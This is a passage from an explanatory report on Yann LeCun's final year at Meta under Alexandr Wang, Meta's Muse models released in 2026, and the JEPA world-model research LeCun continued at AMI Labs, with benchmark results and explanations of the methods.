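### How Wang became LeCun's manager

Zuckerberg's June memo had already put FAIR, and LeCun with it, inside a division that Wang ran. Reports differ on when LeCun's own reporting line changed. Wagner (2025) wrote on 26 July, in *Meta says OpenAI hire is superintelligence group chief scientist*, that LeCun would report to Wang. The Decoder's *LeCun now reports to Alexandr Wang* presented the same change as part of a reorganisation in August. Most likely the reorganisation only formalised what Zuckerberg had decided in June.

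Wagner's Bloomberg article was mainly about Shengjia Zhao, whom Zuckerberg had just named chief scientist of MSL. Zhao was a co-author of the original ChatGPT research paper and had been a key researcher on OpenAI's o1. His appointment raised a question about the role of LeCun, who had been Meta's chief AI scientist since 2018. A person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that LeCun would stay on as chief scientist of FAIR.

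LeCun kept a chief scientist title, but it covered less because FAIR was now one part of MSL. Zhao was chief scientist of the whole division, while LeCun was chief scientist of one laboratory within it. In 2018 LeCun had described his job as including AI strategy for the company, but by July 2025 other people were clearly setting that strategy.

In August Wang divided MSL into four teams and explained the purpose of each in a memo to employees, which Hayden Field of The Verge quotes in *What’s really happening with the hires at Meta Superintelligence Labs*. TBD Lab would train and scale large models "to achieve superintelligence" and explore new directions, such as an "omni model". Two other teams would handle products and infrastructure. FAIR would become "an innovation engine for MSL", and Meta would aim to build many of FAIR's ideas into the larger models TBD Lab was training.

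For most of its history, FAIR had not needed another team to use its ideas, but the memo gave TBD Lab that role. A FAIR researcher who found a better way to train language models could now expect TBD Lab to be interested. It was much less clear what TBD Lab would do with LeCun's work on systems that learned from video by predicting abstract representations. In describing FAIR, Wang did not tell LeCun to stop this research, but it had little to do with the purpose Wang had given the laboratory.

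### What LeCun said about taking orders

LeCun's best-known remark on the subject, "You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do," came from an exchange with Heikkilä about Wang becoming his manager. When she asked how he felt about it, he at first brushed the question off, saying he was used to working with young people because the average Facebook engineer had been 27 when he was twice that age. Heikkilä pointed out that those engineers had not been telling him what to do. LeCun replied that Wang wasn't either, then added that you don't tell a researcher what to do, and certainly not one like him. Quoted without that exchange, the remark sounds as if he walked out because Zuckerberg or Wang had given him an order.

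LeCun was asserting his independence and also saying that Wang, his new manager, had respected it. He did not mention any order from Zuckerberg. Pride may have influenced his answer, since few eminent scientists would enjoy admitting that a 28-year-old was directing their work. But LeCun had no wish to make Wang look good, having just said that Wang had no research experience, so his statement that Wang had left him alone is fairly credible.

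A manager can limit a researcher without giving him orders, by refusing him staff or computing power, delaying his papers, or letting him know that the company would like him to keep his opinions to himself. Whether LeCun was independent in his last months at Meta therefore depends on which kinds of limits are considered.

### What LeCun was still free to do

LeCun seems to have chosen his own research topic until he left Meta. When Heikkilä last met him, at a conference in Paris in the summer of 2025, he was presenting the latest version of his plans for superintelligent machines as Meta's chief AI scientist. She wrote that being executive chair of his new company, rather than chief executive, would give him "the same kind of freedom to do research that he had at Meta". LeCun has never said that anyone at Meta told him to work on language models after 2018.

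His colleagues had less of this freedom. LeCun later said that FAIR's researchers had ended up working towards TBD Lab's short-term goals. The August memo, in which they were told whom their ideas were for, makes this plausible. A researcher in his second year at the company, hoping for a promotion, probably could not ignore such a memo as a Turing Award winner could. This matters for LeCun's own independence too, because a large research programme depends on other people choosing, or at least being allowed, to work on it.

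There is less evidence about staff and computing power. In August 2025 Meta told managers that it was "temporarily pausing hiring" throughout MSL, apart from business-critical roles, according to *Zuckerberg’s AI hires disrupt Meta with swift exits and threats to leave*. Wang's staff would judge requests for exceptions one by one, so LeCun would have needed their approval to hire anyone new for world models that autumn. The pause covered the whole division and was not aimed at him, but exploratory research is rarely business-critical in the short term, so the exceptions would have tended to go to other work. Meta also closed FAIR's robotics group, and in October it cut jobs at the laboratory.

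LeCun's complaints about his last year at Meta concern people and priorities, not computing power. There are no public figures for how much computing power his projects received or whether it fell. The models he was building were far smaller than Meta's language models, so he may not have needed a large share. Meta's large purchases of computers for other work do not by themselves show that his research had too few.

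LeCun said his freedom to publish was under strain, citing talk at Meta of restricting FAIR's papers, but he gave no example of Meta blocking one of his own.

LeCun remained free to speak, whether or not anyone at Meta tried to silence him. In September 2025, when Wang was already his manager, LeCun told an audience at NYU that language models were "doomed". In December, while still a Meta employee but with his departure announced and much less to lose, he told Heikkilä, "I'm not gonna change my mind because some dude thinks I'm wrong." This suggests a real argument with somebody, but losing an argument, or refusing to concede it, is different from being silenced by the company.

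### The case for directing research

The amount Zuckerberg was spending gave him a strong reason to want Meta's researchers working on the same thing. On the October podcast he recalled discussions in late 2025 about spending "$100 billion or $200 billion", and asking Wang whether he was sure it would work. Witman also reports Wang's account that Susan Li, Meta's chief financial officer, took him aside "many times" at a gathering of executives in Hawaii to warn him how badly the company's finances would suffer if the new model failed. Meta now expects to spend $130 billion to $145 billion on capital investment in 2026, nearly twice the $72.2 billion it spent in 2025.

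Goldman (2025), in *Meta wants to speed its race to ‘superintelligence’*, notes that nearly all of Meta's revenue comes from advertising and that analysts thought investors wanted better products that would sell more advertising. In the email announcing the August changes, Wang accepted that reorganisations are disruptive but argued that this one would let Meta reach superintelligence "with more velocity over the long term". Mike Proulx of the research firm Forrester told Goldman that a single aim would give a company lagging its competitors something to rally around.

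LeCun's own complaint that the product teams ignored FAIR's ideas may be the best argument for the August memo. Wang's remedy was to make FAIR responsible for supplying ideas to the group that trained the models, and to say that the group would try to use them. A company wastes its money if it pays for research and then ignores it, so somebody needs the authority to connect research with product development.

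Somebody also has to decide which ideas are worth pursuing before anyone has tried them on a large scale. If TBD Lab mainly wants better language models, FAIR's researchers will bring it ideas for those, and before long nobody at Meta will be working on anything else. That is fine if language models are enough, but if LeCun is right that they are not, Meta would discover this later than necessary and with fewer people who knew the alternatives. World models may have only a small chance of working, but paying a few dozen researchers to explore them would cost very little compared with $130 billion a year.

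Meta could also make a case for asking LeCun to be more discreet, since his public doubts can't have helped it recruit people to build superintelligence. Few companies would accept such comments from a finance chief, but a scientist's job is different. Outsiders could take LeCun's praise of Meta's work seriously partly because he was willing to criticise it. Meta had also accepted his outspokenness for more than a decade, and there is no evidence that it changed its mind in 2025.

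According to the Financial Times's sources, Wang put improving the models first in discussions with Zuckerberg and other executives, some of whom cared more about getting AI products out quickly. In presentations to staff he has talked about AI so intelligent that it might solve the world's problems, which one insider contrasted with other people's focus on social media. In March 2026 Meta set up a separate applied AI group under Maher Saba, who reports to Bosworth and not to Wang, and Kahn writes that many people saw this as Zuckerberg hedging his bets. Wang and LeCun both wanted long-term research but disagreed about what it should be on, and Wang had the job of deciding.

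### Whether it mattered that Wang was not a researcher

Wang did lack research experience, as LeCun said, but Meta had partly made up for this by the time of the interview. Its chief scientist, Zhao, had research experience in the field that mattered most to the company. LeCun had worked under a similar division between management and research since 2018, when he left running FAIR to others, although the people above him had been engineers or researchers.

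Meta defended Wang in a statement to the Financial Times in June 2026, saying "Alex's record speaks for itself" and crediting him with helping to build "one of the strongest research teams in the industry" in less than a year. The statement wasn't a reply to LeCun, whose interview had appeared five months earlier. It didn't address Wang's research experience, and in effect asked people to judge him by what his division produced.

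Russ Salakhutdinov, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University who had been Meta's vice-president of AI research, came closer to answering the criticism. He said that TBD Lab had done a "very impressive" amount in a short time and that Wang "knows what he doesn't know and he's willing to listen", which he treated as a qualification for the job. LeCun had told Heikkilä nearly the same thing about Wang, in some of the same words, just before explaining what Wang lacked.

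But some current and former employees told the newspaper that Wang's leadership was frenetic, that he had oversold fairly small advances, and that they doubted Meta could lead the field under him. One former employee said that Wang, Zuckerberg and TBD Lab had "set a pretty low bar" for their first model. These critics are anonymous, and some may have lost influence when Wang's recruits arrived, so their general opinions are weaker evidence than the specific things they and others described.

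One of those specifics supports LeCun a little. TBD Lab tried to write entirely new software for training its models, but had difficulties and ended up using some of the code and data associated with Llama 4. When Wang later suggested that the lab had built its model "from scratch", some employees were annoyed that he had not acknowledged the Llama team. Researchers' reputations depend on getting credit for their work, so someone who had spent years writing papers would probably have been more careful. The mistake was small, but it is the kind LeCun had in mind when he said that Wang didn't know what puts researchers off.

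### Who left and who arrived

LeCun's forecast that more people would leave is hard to check because he gave no number or date. He made it in the interview right after describing how Zuckerberg had sidelined GenAI, so he was probably talking about the people who had worked on Llama, not Wang's new recruits. Companies in the industry constantly hire from one another, so some departures were almost certain, and he would have been right even if Meta had lost no more people than its competitors.

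The departures that made the news were mostly from Wang's organisation. Several happened before LeCun made a forecast in December, so they don't count towards it. The Decoder's *Meta's superintelligence hires left for OpenAI after only a few weeks* (2025) reports that Ethan Knight left TBD Lab in August, weeks after joining. Avi Verma and Rishabh Agarwal left too, but a Meta spokesperson stressed that they had belonged to the larger division and not to TBD Lab, a distinction The Decoder considered hair-splitting. The article also cites a Financial Times report that even Zhao had threatened to leave.

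Ruoming Pang, a former Apple executive, left TBD Lab for OpenAI after seven months. Andrew Tulloch also resigned, in September 2026. Albergotti (2026), in *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta*, writes that Tulloch had become known as one of the technology industry's best-paid employees, and that he delayed leaving until Meta had successfully launched its AI assistant, Muse. His reasons are unclear. If he was simply unhappy with Wang, he might not have waited, though he may also have had a financial stake in the launch or wanted to finish his work.

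Prominent researchers have also kept joining Meta. Fried (2026) reports in *Meta hires OpenAI veteran Luke Metz* that Metz joined MSL in August 2026. He had returned to OpenAI earlier that year after a period at Thinking Machines Lab, Tulloch's former company. When people move this quickly between three competing laboratories, a single resignation is weak evidence about any one manager. A fair test of LeCun's criticism would compare the share of researchers who left Meta with the shares who left OpenAI, Google and Anthropic over the same months. The individual cases show only that very large offers did not always keep people at Meta for long, and that Wang could still recruit.

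### Muse Spark

Meta released Muse Spark, the first model from Wang's division, on 8 April 2026. It was Meta's first reasoning model and came about a year and a half after OpenAI previewed o1. Meta described it as deliberately small and fast, and as a trial of methods it would then use on larger models. Meta said these methods could match the abilities of Llama 4 Maverick with less than a tenth of the computing power.

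By Meta's own figures, Muse Spark was competitive but not the best. On GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions meant to require PhD-level knowledge, it scored 89.5%, against 94.3% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and just under 93% for the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic. It beat all of them on a difficult test of health questions, with 42.8%. Meta admitted that it was weaker at coding and at long autonomous tasks. Several Meta employees told the Financial Times that colleagues who tried Muse Spark for software development still preferred Anthropic's Claude.

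After what had happened with Llama 4, there was little reason to trust Meta's own scores, as Kahn pointed out at the time. This time, though, Muse Spark was about as good as Meta had said. Artificial Analysis, a company that runs its own tests on AI models and combines the results into an index, had early access and gave it 52 points. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored higher, according to Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark* (2026).

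Muse Spark is reasonable evidence that a manager without a research background could rebuild Meta's language models. Wang did it in about nine months, though with help from Llama 4's code, Zhao's expertise and an enormous budget. Muse Spark isn't evidence about whether language models lead to superintelligence, because it only caught up with other language models. LeCun could also say that copying what had worked at OpenAI was the same safe approach he had complained about in GenAI, though if so, it worked much better the second time.

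### Later models

Meta followed Muse Spark with at least seven more language models in 2026:

| Month | Model | Weights | Score on the Artificial Analysis index |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Muse Spark | Closed | 52 |
| July | Muse Spark 1.1 | Closed | 51 |
| August | Muse Spark 1.2 | Closed | 57 |
| August | Muse Glimmer | Open | Not given |
| September | Muse Spark 1.3 | Closed | 61 |
| October | Muse Wonder Full | Closed | 56 |
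| October | Muse Spark Open | Open | Not given |
| November | Muse Ember | Closed | 36 |

Scores from different months aren't directly comparable because Artificial Analysis keeps changing the index. Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.1* (2026) lists the first Muse Spark at 43 points on the revised scale instead of 52, so the July model scored eight points higher than its predecessor, not one point lower. By September, Artificial Analysis was giving the July model 53 points. Muse Wonder Full scored lower in October than Muse Spark 1.3 had in September, very likely because of another revision, since Meta called the Wonder models its most capable yet.

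Comparisons within a single version of the index are more useful, and they show Meta gaining on its rivals through the summer. In July, Muse Spark 1.1 was nine points behind the leader, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. In September, Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.3* (2026) gave 62 points to a version of the new model available only to Meta's partners, behind only Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5. The public version scored 61. Llama 4's best score also belonged to a version the public could not get, but a one-point gap is minor. Two days later, Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked Meta third among all AI laboratories, ahead of Google.

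The improvement was fastest in some areas where Muse Spark had been weak. Artificial Analysis (2026) reports that Muse Spark 1.1 scored 1371 on a test of professional work that uses chess-style ratings, and that its successor scored 1631 a month later. If the ratings work like LMArena's, a judge would prefer the newer model's work about 82% of the time. The newer model still ranked only fifth, more than 200 points behind Claude Opus 5.

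Meta made its strongest claim on 12 October, with Muse Wonder and the more powerful Muse Wonder Full. *Meta releases Muse Wonder AI models* (Riley, 2026) reports mixed results. On a very strict test of legal work, Muse Wonder Full passed 13.1% of tasks and the best rival, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, passed 8.6%. Muse Wonder Full scored 57.5% on a test of long programming tasks, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5's 46.3%, but 59% on another that involves rebuilding whole programs, behind Opus 5.5's 70.5%. Meta cautioned that the first programming test was not a controlled comparison, and that it might not have set up its competitors' models as well as it could have. On the Artificial Analysis index, which doesn't depend on Meta's testing, Muse Wonder Full was two points behind Opus 5.5.

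The newest model, Muse Ember, is small and cheap, and Meta intends it for routine jobs such as extracting information from documents. Meta's *Introducing Our Smallest, Most Efficient Model* (2026) reports that it matches the best score of Claude Haiku 5.5, Anthropic's small model, for about a third of the cost per task. So Meta's models were strong in late 2026, and some were very good value, but the company did not have the best model overall. Competitors have released new models since Muse Wonder came out, and October's two-point gap may have widened.

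Zuckerberg can also point to some commercial success, which Meta could not reasonably claim for Llama 4. Witman reports that Muse, a personal assistant app that can carry out tasks for its user, came out in the United States on 8 September and had more than 2.5 million downloads in about two weeks.

### From closed models back to open ones

Muse Spark was the first major Meta language model since Llama 1 that outside developers could not simply download. At first Meta used it almost entirely in its own products and gave access to only a few partners, so it was harder for outsiders to use than OpenAI's or Anthropic's paid models. The change fits what several people told the Financial Times, that Wang had argued for more emphasis on proprietary models. It also gave some support to LeCun's worry at the start of the year about how open Meta would remain.

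Meta then partly reversed itself. In July it opened a public preview of Muse Spark 1.1 to developers, who could build products on the model but not download it, according to Weiss (2026), in *Meta releases latest update of AI model Muse Spark*. In August it released Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model that SiliconANGLE's *Meta releases open-source Muse Glimmer model with 30B parameters* (2026) describes as open source. On 15 October it released Muse Spark Open, which has 816 billion parameters, twice as many as Llama 4 Maverick, and uses 42 billion of them for each token. Meta says in *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) that two of Apple's most powerful desktop computers can run the model together.

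The title of that announcement is carefully worded, since Chinese companies have led in open-weights models for much of the time since DeepSeek overtook Llama. The licence also limits commercial use, as Llama's did, though Meta says many developers can use the model for free. Meta did not share the weights of Muse Wonder, which it had released three days earlier. Under Zuckerberg's old policy, Meta gave away the best language models it was willing to release at all. By October 2026 it was giving away good models and charging for its best, which is more usual for a software business but less open than LeCun had argued for when he pressed Meta to release Llama 2.

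## The world-model research LeCun took out of Meta

LeCun could take his research with him because most of it was already public. In June 2025, the month Meta hired Wang, FAIR released V-JEPA 2, a model that learns from video and can guide a robot arm. FAIR also published the code, so anyone could build on it, including Meta after LeCun left. Meta's main loss was some of the people who knew the work best. Michael Rabbat, one of the two researchers the V-JEPA 2 paper lists as contacts, is now a co-founder of AMI Labs and its vice-president for world models, according to French Tech Journal. His co-author Matthew Muckley moved there too.

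*追逐通用人工智能，世界模型多头并进* (蒋, 2026) traces world models to the psychologist Kenneth Craik, who suggested in 1943 that the mind carries a small model of reality and of its own possible actions, and uses it to try things out in advance. In 2022, LeCun proposed the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA), a way for machines to learn such a model.

### How JEPA learns

Suppose the training example is a few seconds of video in which a car passes behind a tree. Training then goes as follows:

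1. The system hides part of the video. The incomplete clip is the input *x* and the complete clip is the target *y*.
2. A neural network called an encoder turns *x* into a list of numbers, its representation *E*(*x*). A second encoder turns *y* into *E*′(*y*).
3. Another network, the predictor *P*, takes *E*(*x*) and an indication of which part is missing, and estimates the representation of *y*.
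4. Training adjusts the networks to reduce the error

error = ‖*P*(*E*(*x*)) − *E*′(*y*)‖.

JEPA predicts a representation of the hidden part of a video rather than its pixels. A system that predicts pixels has to predict every leaf on a tree, even though nothing in the clip shows how the leaves will move. JEPA's encoders can omit the leaves and keep the position and speed of a car, which the predictor has some chance of getting right.

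### Collapse and how to prevent it

JEPA's freedom to leave things out is also its main weakness, because the encoders can leave out everything. If both encoders produce the same numbers *c* for every video, and the predictor also produces *c*, the error is ‖*c* − *c*‖ = 0, even though the model cannot distinguish one video from another. Researchers call this failure collapse.

V-JEPA 2 uses two tricks to avoid learning to give the same output for every input. Its second encoder is a slowly updated average of earlier versions of the first, and training doesn't adjust it directly. This works well in practice, but constant outputs would still give zero error, so the tricks only make training unlikely to reach that solution.

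In 2021 LeCun, Adrien Bardes and Jean Ponce proposed a method called VICReg, which penalises collapse explicitly. It looks at the representations of a whole batch of examples, each of them a list of *d* numbers, and adds two terms to the error. The variance term is

*v* = (1/*d*) Σⱼ max(0, 1 − *s*ⱼ),

where *s*ⱼ is the standard deviation of the *j*th number across the batch. If the encoder gives the same output for everything, every *s*ⱼ is zero and the penalty is 1. If every number varies enough, the penalty disappears.

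An encoder could still cheat by working out one useful number and copying it *d* times. The covariance term prevents this:

*c* = (1/*d*) Σᵢ≠ⱼ *C*ᵢⱼ²,

where *C*ᵢⱼ measures how far the *i*th and *j*th numbers rise and fall together. For a thousand copies of a number with a standard deviation of 1, every *C*ᵢⱼ is 1 and the penalty is 999. The encoder can only bring it down by making the numbers carry different information. Developers have to choose how much weight to give each term, and a poor choice can spoil the training.

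Randall Balestriero and LeCun published a simpler method, *LeJEPA* (2025), in the month LeCun announced his departure. Its only requirement, called SIGReg, is that the representations of many examples together form an isotropic Gaussian, a bell curve with the same spread in every direction. Checking this directly in a thousand dimensions is hard, so SIGReg projects the representations onto random directions and compares each one-dimensional result with an ordinary bell curve. Collapsed representations fail because they give a single spike in every direction. An encoder that repeats the same numbers across dimensions also fails, because the difference between two copies is always zero.

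Balestriero and LeCun prove that this distribution minimises the worst-case error on later tasks. They tested the method on more than 60 network designs, the largest with 1.8 billion parameters. Its core takes fewer than 50 lines of code. The method improves on what they call "ad-hoc combinations" of earlier tricks. However, the distribution that is best in the worst case may not be best for learning how things move. According to French Tech Journal, later work at AMI Labs found that a sparse representation, in which most of the numbers are zero, can make prediction easier.

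Other laboratories have taken up the general approach. In his slides (hosted by French Tech Journal) for an April 2026 lecture at Brown University, LeCun noted that a Google Scholar search for JEPA found more than 1,300 papers.

### Planning with a world model

A model that can fill in missing pieces of video still doesn't know what a robot's movements will do. To plan, it needs a predictor that starts from the present representation, *z*_now, and also takes in the robot's actions, one after another. The user supplies a picture of the goal, the encoder turns it into *z*_goal, and the system looks for the actions *a*₁, …, *a*ₜ that minimise

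‖*P*(*z*_now; *a*₁, …, *a*ₜ) − *z*_goal‖.

The robot version of V-JEPA 2 searches for each movement by repeated guessing. In one experiment it drew 800 random candidate movements, predicted the result of each, kept those that ended nearest the goal and drew new candidates around them. It did this ten times, making 8,000 predictions for a single movement. The robot then carried out the chosen movement, took another picture and started the search again.

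Given a goal and an accurate enough predictor, the system can do a particular task without being shown how or rewarded for succeeding.

### V-JEPA 2

*V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025), which LeCun co-authored, describes the most advanced version of this work that FAIR had published when he left. The team trained an encoder with a billion parameters on more than a million hours of internet video and a million still images.

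That is over sixty times the 16,000 hours that LeCun says a four-year-old has been awake, so his own method had not come close to the child's efficiency either. The comparison isn't entirely fair, since the model was trained on short, low-resolution clips and could not touch anything.

V-JEPA 2 did well on tests of motion. It correctly identified the action in 77.3% of clips of people handling objects, compared with 69.7% for the best other model that Assran and colleagues tested in the same way. In another test, it was given video of someone cooking, filmed from the cook's point of view, and had to predict the cook's action one second later. The correct action was among its top five predictions 39.7% of the time. The previous record was 27.6%, set by a system with 8 billion parameters that used a language model. V-JEPA 2 was less accurate when predicting more than a second ahead.

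Assran and colleagues connected V-JEPA 2 to a language model to answer questions about videos. The combined system scored 84% on one perception test, the best result for a system of its size. Language models were therefore already useful to LeCun's own project, which is more consistent with his claim that they are insufficient than with his claim that they are a dead end.

For the robot experiment, the team kept the encoder unchanged and trained a new predictor with 300 million parameters on less than 62 hours of recordings of a robot arm. The recordings included failed attempts and were not labeled with what the robot was trying to do. The team then ran the model on arms in two laboratories that did not appear in the recordings and compared it with Octo, an openly available model that learns by imitating recorded movements.

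| Task | V-JEPA 2 | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Move while holding a cup | 75% | 15% |
| Move while holding a box | 75% | 70% |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up a box and place it | 65% | 10% |

These results are impressive for 62 hours of data, but the percentages are rough. Each laboratory made ten attempts per task, and 16 successes in 20 is consistent with a true success rate from about 60% to 90%. Chance may also explain why the robot seems better at picking up a cup and placing it than at just grasping one.

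Assran and colleagues also tested Cosmos, a model from the chip company Nvidia that predicts by generating video. Cosmos needed four minutes to choose each movement and never managed to pick up and place an object. V-JEPA 2 took 16 seconds while considering ten times as many candidates, so it evaluated each one about 150 times faster. This comparison is the paper's best evidence for predicting representations instead of pixels. Part of the gap must come from size, since Cosmos had 7 billion parameters. FAIR's team also had to adapt Cosmos to a task that, as far as they knew, nobody had tried it on.

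The paper reports the work's limits. The researchers tried several camera positions by hand before finding one that worked. For the pick-and-place tasks, they gave the robot two intermediate pictures as well as the final one, first of the object in its grip and then of the object near its destination, so a person had already broken the task into steps. In the comparison with Cosmos, both models planned only one movement ahead, and each movement was limited to about 13 centimetres.

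The model also could not plan reliably over long periods. The number of possible action sequences grows exponentially with their length, and the model's predictions suffer from what the paper calls error accumulation, because each one builds on the last. LeCun had made the same complaint about language models. V-JEPA 2 handles this much as they do, by acting, checking the result and correcting itself, so if error accumulation is a fatal flaw, it would seem to be one for V-JEPA 2 too.

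V-JEPA 2 was good research, and Gary Marcus was too harsh in dismissing LeCun's years of work on world models at Meta. But V-JEPA 2 was not close to a product, and a manager looking for one in the summer of 2025 could reasonably have given it low priority.

### Why the work left Meta

LeCun went to see Zuckerberg in November 2025 and told him he could do the work "faster, cheaper, and better outside of Meta". In *Yann LeCun Raises $1 Billion to Build AI*, he explains that he could share the cost of development with other companies. He remembers Zuckerberg replying, "OK, we can work together."

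Cost can't have been much of an obstacle for Meta. Training the largest V-JEPA 2 model took the equivalent of one chip running for about seven years, or a hundred chips for less than a month, going by the figures in the V-JEPA 2 paper.

The claim that the research would go "faster" at LeCun's own company is more convincing, because everyone there would be working on world models and he could hire people without asking Wang's staff.

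He also had good reason to think he could do this research better elsewhere, if jet engines and factories were the first uses. He told Gamble, in *AI for the Real World*, that AMI is building general models for any situation "where you need an intelligent system to run something physical". A model of a jet engine needs sensor readings that only the engine's makers and owners have. They would probably be more willing to share those readings with AMI, a small company with no other business, than with Meta, which had little reason to spend years trying to persuade them.

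Secrecy is harder to assess as a reason. According to TeamDay's *Yann LeCun on AMI, World Models, and Why LLMs Aren't Enough*, LeCun argues that unpublished work isn't research, because scientists inside a company will fool themselves with their own hype. Meta had still let FAIR publish V-JEPA 2 in full, including the code, only five months before he resigned, but he was worried about what the company might do next.

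Meta still had uses for a good world model. It sells smart glasses, and Bloomberg reported in February 2025 that it had formed a team to develop humanoid robots. An assistant in smart glasses would have to do nearly the same task as predicting what a cook will do next. But V-JEPA 2's top five predictions included the correct action only about 40% of the time, even when looking just one second ahead. Wearers also want to ask questions and hear answers, so Meta needed a language model in any case.

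Zuckerberg may therefore have lost little by agreeing. Meta kept the code and could buy the finished technology later if AMI succeeded, without paying for its development. LeCun announced in November that Meta would be a partner of the new company, and in March 2026 he confirmed talks about putting AMI's systems into future Ray-Ban Meta glasses, according to domain-b's *Ex-Meta AI chief Yann LeCun’s AMI raises $1.03 billion*. But other companies can make the same arrangement, which is a risk for Meta. Samsung, which competes with it in headsets, is one of AMI's investors.

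### AMI Labs

LeCun is AMI's executive chairman, and Alexandre LeBrun runs the company as chief executive. LeBrun worked under LeCun at FAIR and then co-founded Nabla, which makes AI software for doctors. The division of labour is similar to the one LeCun had at Meta after 2018, but this time he chose the manager.

AMI Labs was looking for €500 million in December 2025, Fortune reported. *Official launch* (AMI Labs, 2026) announced on 10 March that the company had raised about €890 million ($1.03 billion). Five investors led the round: Cathay Innovation, Greycroft, Hiro Capital, HV Capital and Jeff Bezos's investment office. Nvidia, Toyota Ventures and Singapore's state investor Temasek also took part. LeCun has confirmed that Meta did not invest. A company's first funding is usually called a seed round, but this one was so large that the people involved called it a "coconut" round, according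 to *The entire industry is digging the same trench* (Knees and Holtermann, 2026).

Investors valued AMI at $3.5 billion before the new money and about $4.5 billion after it, so they got roughly 23% of a company less than three months old. They must have been paying mainly for LeCun's reputation and the small chance of a very large success. The sum shows he was right that investors were ready to fund years of research. It is weak evidence that the research will work, because investors of this kind expect most of their investments to fail.

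LeCun also works outside AMI. He still teaches at New York University, and in August 2026 he became a partner in an investment firm, 224 Ventures, after his attempt to raise a separate fund failed. These commitments matter less because he does not run AMI from day to day.

### Papers, models and customers

AMI has kept its promise to publish, at least for papers. Which papers are AMI's is harder to say, because LeCun also works with university researchers. One of the best known, by Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), lists him under New York University and doesn't mention the company. It describes LeWorldModel, a JEPA with only 15 million parameters that learns directly from pixels. Developers have one setting to tune instead of six, and can train the model on a single chip in a few hours. The model plans up to 48 times faster than world models built on large pre-trained models. Its prediction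 error, used as a measure of surprise, is large when something physically impossible happens on screen.

LeWorldModel handles simple simulated tasks, and a university could easily have paid for the work. AMI's billion dollars make sense only if the method also works on a much larger scale.

Other papers address weaknesses that remained in V-JEPA 2. Most world models stop learning once training ends, so their plans can fail when conditions change. *AdaJEPA* (2026), by Ying Wang, Bounou and colleagues including LeCun, proposes a model that adapts while in use. *H-JEPA* (2026) tackles long plans with a model that has several levels. The higher levels look further ahead in larger steps and ignore detail, while the lower ones work out the immediate movements, much as a person planning a trip decides to take the train before thinking about how to open the front door. H-JEPA planned better than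 a single-level model and used a fraction of the computing power.

*RoboJEPA* (2026) returned to the robot arm in October. This time the researchers gave the robot only a picture of the final state, and it had to work out the intermediate steps. Models of every size tested, including very small ones, had some success at grasping, lifting and placing objects. French Tech Journal, whose short news summaries are not always reliable, attributes H-JEPA to AMI and reports that the company's robot planner succeeded in 70% of pick-and-place attempts. If that planner is RoboJEPA, it did about as well as V-JEPA 2 with less help.

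To give the robot a goal, the researchers still had to move it through a fixed motion, put the object in place by hand and photograph the result. This is fine for an experiment, but a household robot would be of little use if its owner had to tidy the kitchen first to show it the goal.

AMI has been less open about everything else. In August FutureSearch's *Forecasting AMI Labs, Yann LeCun's Bet Against LLMs* noted that AMI had released its papers without model weights, whereas FAIR under LeCun had released both together. In September Rabbat told a conference that the company was in a "research and building phase" and would not discuss product plans, according to ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026). Withholding product plans is different from hiding research, and one AMI researcher has helped create an open-source platform for testing world models. But LeCun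 has also said AMI will build open-source technology, and so far it has mostly released papers rather than models or code that outsiders can run.

AMI's customers are mostly prospective. Nabla has an exclusive partnership to build healthcare software on AMI's models, but Nabla was LeBrun's own company, so the deal is weak evidence of wider demand. In October, TradeArabia's *G42 and Yann LeCun’s AMI Labs sign MoUs* (2026) reported memoranda of understanding on physical and industrial AI with the Abu Dhabi technology group G42 and its subsidiary Analog. Such memoranda usually don't commit anyone to buying anything.

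### Did the "baby" versions arrive?

LeCun told Heikkilä in December 2025 that "baby" versions of his systems would be ready within a year, but he did not say what would count as one. If a research prototype counts, he was right, because by the following October his circle had published systems that learn from video, plan on several levels and control a real robot arm. By that standard, though, the forecast was modest, since V-JEPA 2 could already do some of this when he made it.

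If he meant something a customer could use, the forecast has failed or, at best, will come true late. AMI had released no product by the autumn. LeCun seems to have moved the date, since he told the BBC in July that AMI would spend the rest of the year refining its model and hoped for industrial uses in 2027. FutureSearch expects the first public product, model or programming interface in May 2028, with a range from early 2027 to 2031. Its forecaster admits to believing in language models, so the estimate may be somewhat pessimistic.

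A delay of a year or two would not be unusual for research of this kind, but it means that LeCun's departure has not yet led to any work he clearly could not have done at Meta.

### Rivals

AMI is one of many companies building world models, and the term covers very different things. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, whom 蒋 quotes, says the term has come to stand for whatever today's AI lacks. She points out that nobody knows what such a model should represent, or whether an internal model of physical reality would lead to general intelligence. Even if LeCun builds an excellent controller for factories, he could still be wrong about how to reach human-level AI.

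World Labs, founded by the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, builds models that generate virtual worlds. Its *Atlas* (2026), released in September, can turn a single image into up to a minute of sharp video with a moving camera, and can rebuild a real scene in three dimensions from photographs. Atlas uses diffusion, which refines random noise into one plausible picture and so avoids the blurry averages that LeCun warns about. It may put the wrong furniture in a room that its input images don't show, but that often doesn't matter in a game or in a simulator for training robots.

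Generating this detail takes a lot of time and computing power, and a planner may have to consider thousands of futures before each movement. V-JEPA 2's advantage over Cosmos would matter for such planning. But companies building generative models can meanwhile make money in other ways. World Labs already sells a product for creating explorable scenes, and Fortune (2026) describes a start-up, Overworld, that builds game worlds whose scenery changes as a character moves through it. In September World Labs (2026) agreed to join the chip company AMD, which should give it far more computing power than AMI has.

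Systems built on language models may be the more serious competition. Google DeepMind has extended its Gemini model to robots by treating movement as another kind of output, and has partnerships with manufacturers including Boston Dynamics, according to the investment-research company Sacra. People can tell such a robot what to do, which is much more convenient than showing it a photograph of the finished job. Assran and colleagues also wanted their robot to accept goals in words.

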